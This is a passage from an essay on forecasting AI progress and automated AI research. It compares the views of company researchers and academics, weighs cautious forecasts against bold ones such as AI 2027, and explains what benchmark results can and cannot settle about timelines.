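By these standards, Participant 1, a company scientist, gave Field a strong answer, naming a trend, a doubling time and a number of doublings, from which anyone can work out the date. Owen also asked about recent, concrete experience by having people describe a typical working day. Asking why someone expects automation in 2040 is less likely to get a reliable answer, because they may have settled on that date over several years and forgotten what persuaded them.

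Asking people what would change their minds is useful, but their answers are predictions about their own behaviour. The cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's structured disagreements are also predictions of this kind. Researchers could test them by recording what each forecaster says would change their forecast, then asking again after one of those events happens. LEAP's repeated surveys are well suited to this.

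Estimates of the time AI saves also depend on a guess about how long the work would have taken without it. That may be one reason programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Survey wording can affect timelines, much as position affected which stockings people chose. AI Impacts' respondents put an even chance of automating all tasks either 20 or 40 years away, depending on how the question was asked. A respondent asked to justify the earlier date would probably cite recent progress in AI, not the form of the question. Temperament may also influence a date without the forecaster noticing. *Self-Knowledge*, a later review by Wilson and Dunn, lists personality and attitudes among the things that involve mental processes people cannot observe in themselves.

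The sceptics and concerned participants in the institute's 2023 project could state each other's best arguments, so knowing an argument well is only weak evidence that it shaped someone's forecast.

An argument is just as strong when it isn't the real reason for an expert's forecast. If experiments need scarce computing power, automated research will be slower, whether or not that influenced the person who mentioned it. Misreported reasons are a bigger problem when counting how many experts forecast a date because of a particular obstacle, or predicting how those experts will react if the obstacle disappears.

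### Company researchers and academics

In Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Most participants from nonprofits and other companies also saw major obstacles, while former frontier-company researchers were divided. The groups were small, with seven current frontier-company researchers and nine academics, and the AI model that sorted their answers was given each person's workplace.

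Some participants attributed the divide to first-hand experience. Participant 10, who used to work at a frontier company, said that people inside remember the state of AI two and four years earlier and the objections that later proved false. Participant 6, a company scientist, found academics less "clued in" than many politicians. But if experience fully explained the divide, former company researchers should be nearly as confident as current ones. There were only four former researchers, however, and they may have left before the latest advances.

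Self-selection could produce the same divide without anyone changing their mind. Company participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join frontier companies. If doubters are also more likely to leave those companies, that would help explain why former employees are divided.

Sceptical participants pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their AI will do. This explains public claims better than the interviews, since Field and colleagues promised anonymity and most participants described automated AI research as a severe risk. Still, people may come to sincerely believe what their employer has an interest in saying. All the company participants reported regular discussions of self-improving AI at work, and Participant 6 said that company leaders encourage these discussions.

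Academics also face pressures. Participant 13, a professor, called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticise appear not to know enough. Participant 18, a PhD student, said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participant 7, who works at a company, thought academics feared losing funding. But these pressures don't determine what everyone believes. Participant 13, for example, saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

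Region may also matter. Participants with connections to Germany, Britain or China described more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley. Most of the frontier companies are American, so a difference between regions could be mistaken for a difference between employers.

These explanations are mostly the participants' own theories. As Ericsson and Simon point out, people can't remember why they reasoned differently from another group, because their thinking never included that comparison. Researchers would have to test the theories in other ways:

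- They could question people before they join a frontier company, a year later, and after they leave. If self-selection is the cause, recruits will already be more confident than the colleagues who stay in academia. If experience or company culture is the cause, their confidence will grow after they join.
- They could give academics several months' access to a company's internal models and research records without employing them. If the academics became more confident, this would support the explanation from experience.
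- They could compare what people say publicly with their anonymous forecasts, and reward accuracy. Academics who are more confident in private are probably holding back because of academic norms, and company employees who are less confident in private are probably promoting their employer. This test would miss sincere beliefs that a workplace has shaped.

If company researchers really do know more, they should also forecast the next year or two of AI progress better than academics do.

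### Forecasts that were too cautious

Many experts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results for 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, those with known answers by 2025. Four of these questions covered AI's scores on three benchmarks and whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average, experts had given these four outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

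The participants overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would be by 2024 and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

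LEAP's panelists have also been too cautious about coding. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems in total, which makes the advance look smaller.

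AI nearly overtook the panel's forecast for the time horizon even sooner. The panel expected the longest horizon at an 80% success rate to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and 18 days later METR reported 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview, which was more than four-fifths of the expected rise.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert also gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings. If that took until January 2030, each doubling would take about 32 months, compared with roughly four months on recent trends. Experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but many probably answered before they saw METR's result.

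### Forecasts that were too bold

The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on its numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real lead was probably two months at most. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

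In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's speed, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects growth in computing power and staff to slow.

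The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. The forecasters averaged over categories, such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but nearly half of those concerned computing power. The forecasters also graded their own scenario. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, a writer who appears to be one of them said that a low score for AI's uplift mainly reflected a revised view of how much AI was helping researchers at the start.

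Missing the scenario's dates also doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was bad. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his coauthors accepted that a detailed story was less likely to come true than a vague one. The scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

The scenario and LEAP can be compared directly on the time horizon. On a typical path at the scenario's pace, the horizon at an 80% success rate would reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The median LEAP expert expected 3.4 hours. After METR's result in May, reaching 120 hours would have required a doubling every six or seven weeks, so the scenario now looks much too fast on this measure. The LEAP forecast also looks wrong, but because it is too slow.

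Some other bold predictions for 2025 also missed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, rates as "mostly false" Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, though AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and none did. One miss at 60% is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, and such collections over-represent striking claims.

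Anthropic's prediction of very powerful AI by early 2027 will soon face a similar test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance at around 6%. If the prediction fails, that will count against the view from inside the company, but it won't show whether insiders were misled by their experience or wanted to impress investors.

### Whether good reasons led to accurate forecasts

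A survey of 421 people, most with a few years' experience in AI at most, allows a more direct check because some of them explained their forecasts for 2025. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
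|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

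The forecasts for FrontierMath and SWE-bench are less impressive than they look, because some participants already knew of a jump in the scores. During the survey, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench.

Sound reasons did not always lead to accurate forecasts. Forecasters who expected high scores on SWE-bench argued that companies trained their models specifically for it and that its tasks suited the newest models. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right, yet the median forecast was too high. Faults in the benchmark may partly explain the error. In an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026, at least 59.4% of 138 difficult problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

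Many forecasters who gave reasons for their Cybench forecasts stressed the test's difficulty or companies' likely reluctance to publish high scores, instead of extending the trend in scores. Their forecasts were too low. But extending a trend could also fail. Many forecasters expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold.

Some of the explanations were weak. One person who forecast a low RE-Bench score called it a naive guess, and a few others forecast scores above Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible score. Since only a few dozen people gave reasons, the survey can't show how much a forecast improves with better reasoning.

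### Owen's predictions after two years

The eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 made five-year predictions, which run until 2029. The table compares their views with the situation in October 2026, before that period ends.

| Prediction | Held by | Position after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Automation will centre on writing and fixing code | All 8 | Correct so far |
| Agents will write code and run experiments from a plain-language description | 2 | Largely true for self-contained work, though people often have to step in |
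| Assistants will improve but take over few tasks completely | 4 | Too cautious about coding, still possible for other work |
| Assistants will help with easier programming but do little for research | 2 | Too cautious about programming, unclear for research as a whole |

All eight researchers doubted that AI would take over forming hypotheses or interpreting results by 2029. Their doubt still looks reasonable, since expert reviewers rejected the conclusions that Kirgis and colleagues' agents drew.

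Scoring predictions before their deadline tends to favour the optimists, because a prediction that AI will do something by 2029 can come true in 2026, but nobody can confirm before 2029 that AI will not do it. The optimists' strongest claim, that agents could take over at least half of researchers' time, remains unconfirmed. Kwa's estimate that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output would roughly support it, but METR's latest trials of programmers could not rule out that AI had no effect.

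### Why benchmark forecasts cannot settle the argument

In the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to match humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People can expect automation to come late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, who expects full automation to take decades, partly because he thinks benchmark scores are a weaker sign of how close it is.

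Benchmarks such as RE-Bench leave out much of the messier work of real research, so a high score is compatible with both early and late automation.

How much a benchmark result should change someone's mind about timelines depends on how differently people with short and long timelines predicted it. Suppose someone thinks short and long timelines are equally likely. If people with short timelines gave the result a 60% chance and people with long timelines gave it 50%, the result should raise that person's confidence in short timelines only from 50% to about 55% (0.6 / 1.1). If the two groups had given it 40% and 4%, that confidence should rise to about 91% (0.4 / 0.44).

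Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions was also almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks. Those views were about catastrophe, not timelines, but the result shows that a good short-range record may be little help in answering more distant questions.

One of the tournament's remaining questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, is closer to the real disagreement. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If he does, the experts' forecast will have been much closer, but if he doesn't, the result will barely separate the two groups, because both thought that outcome very likely.
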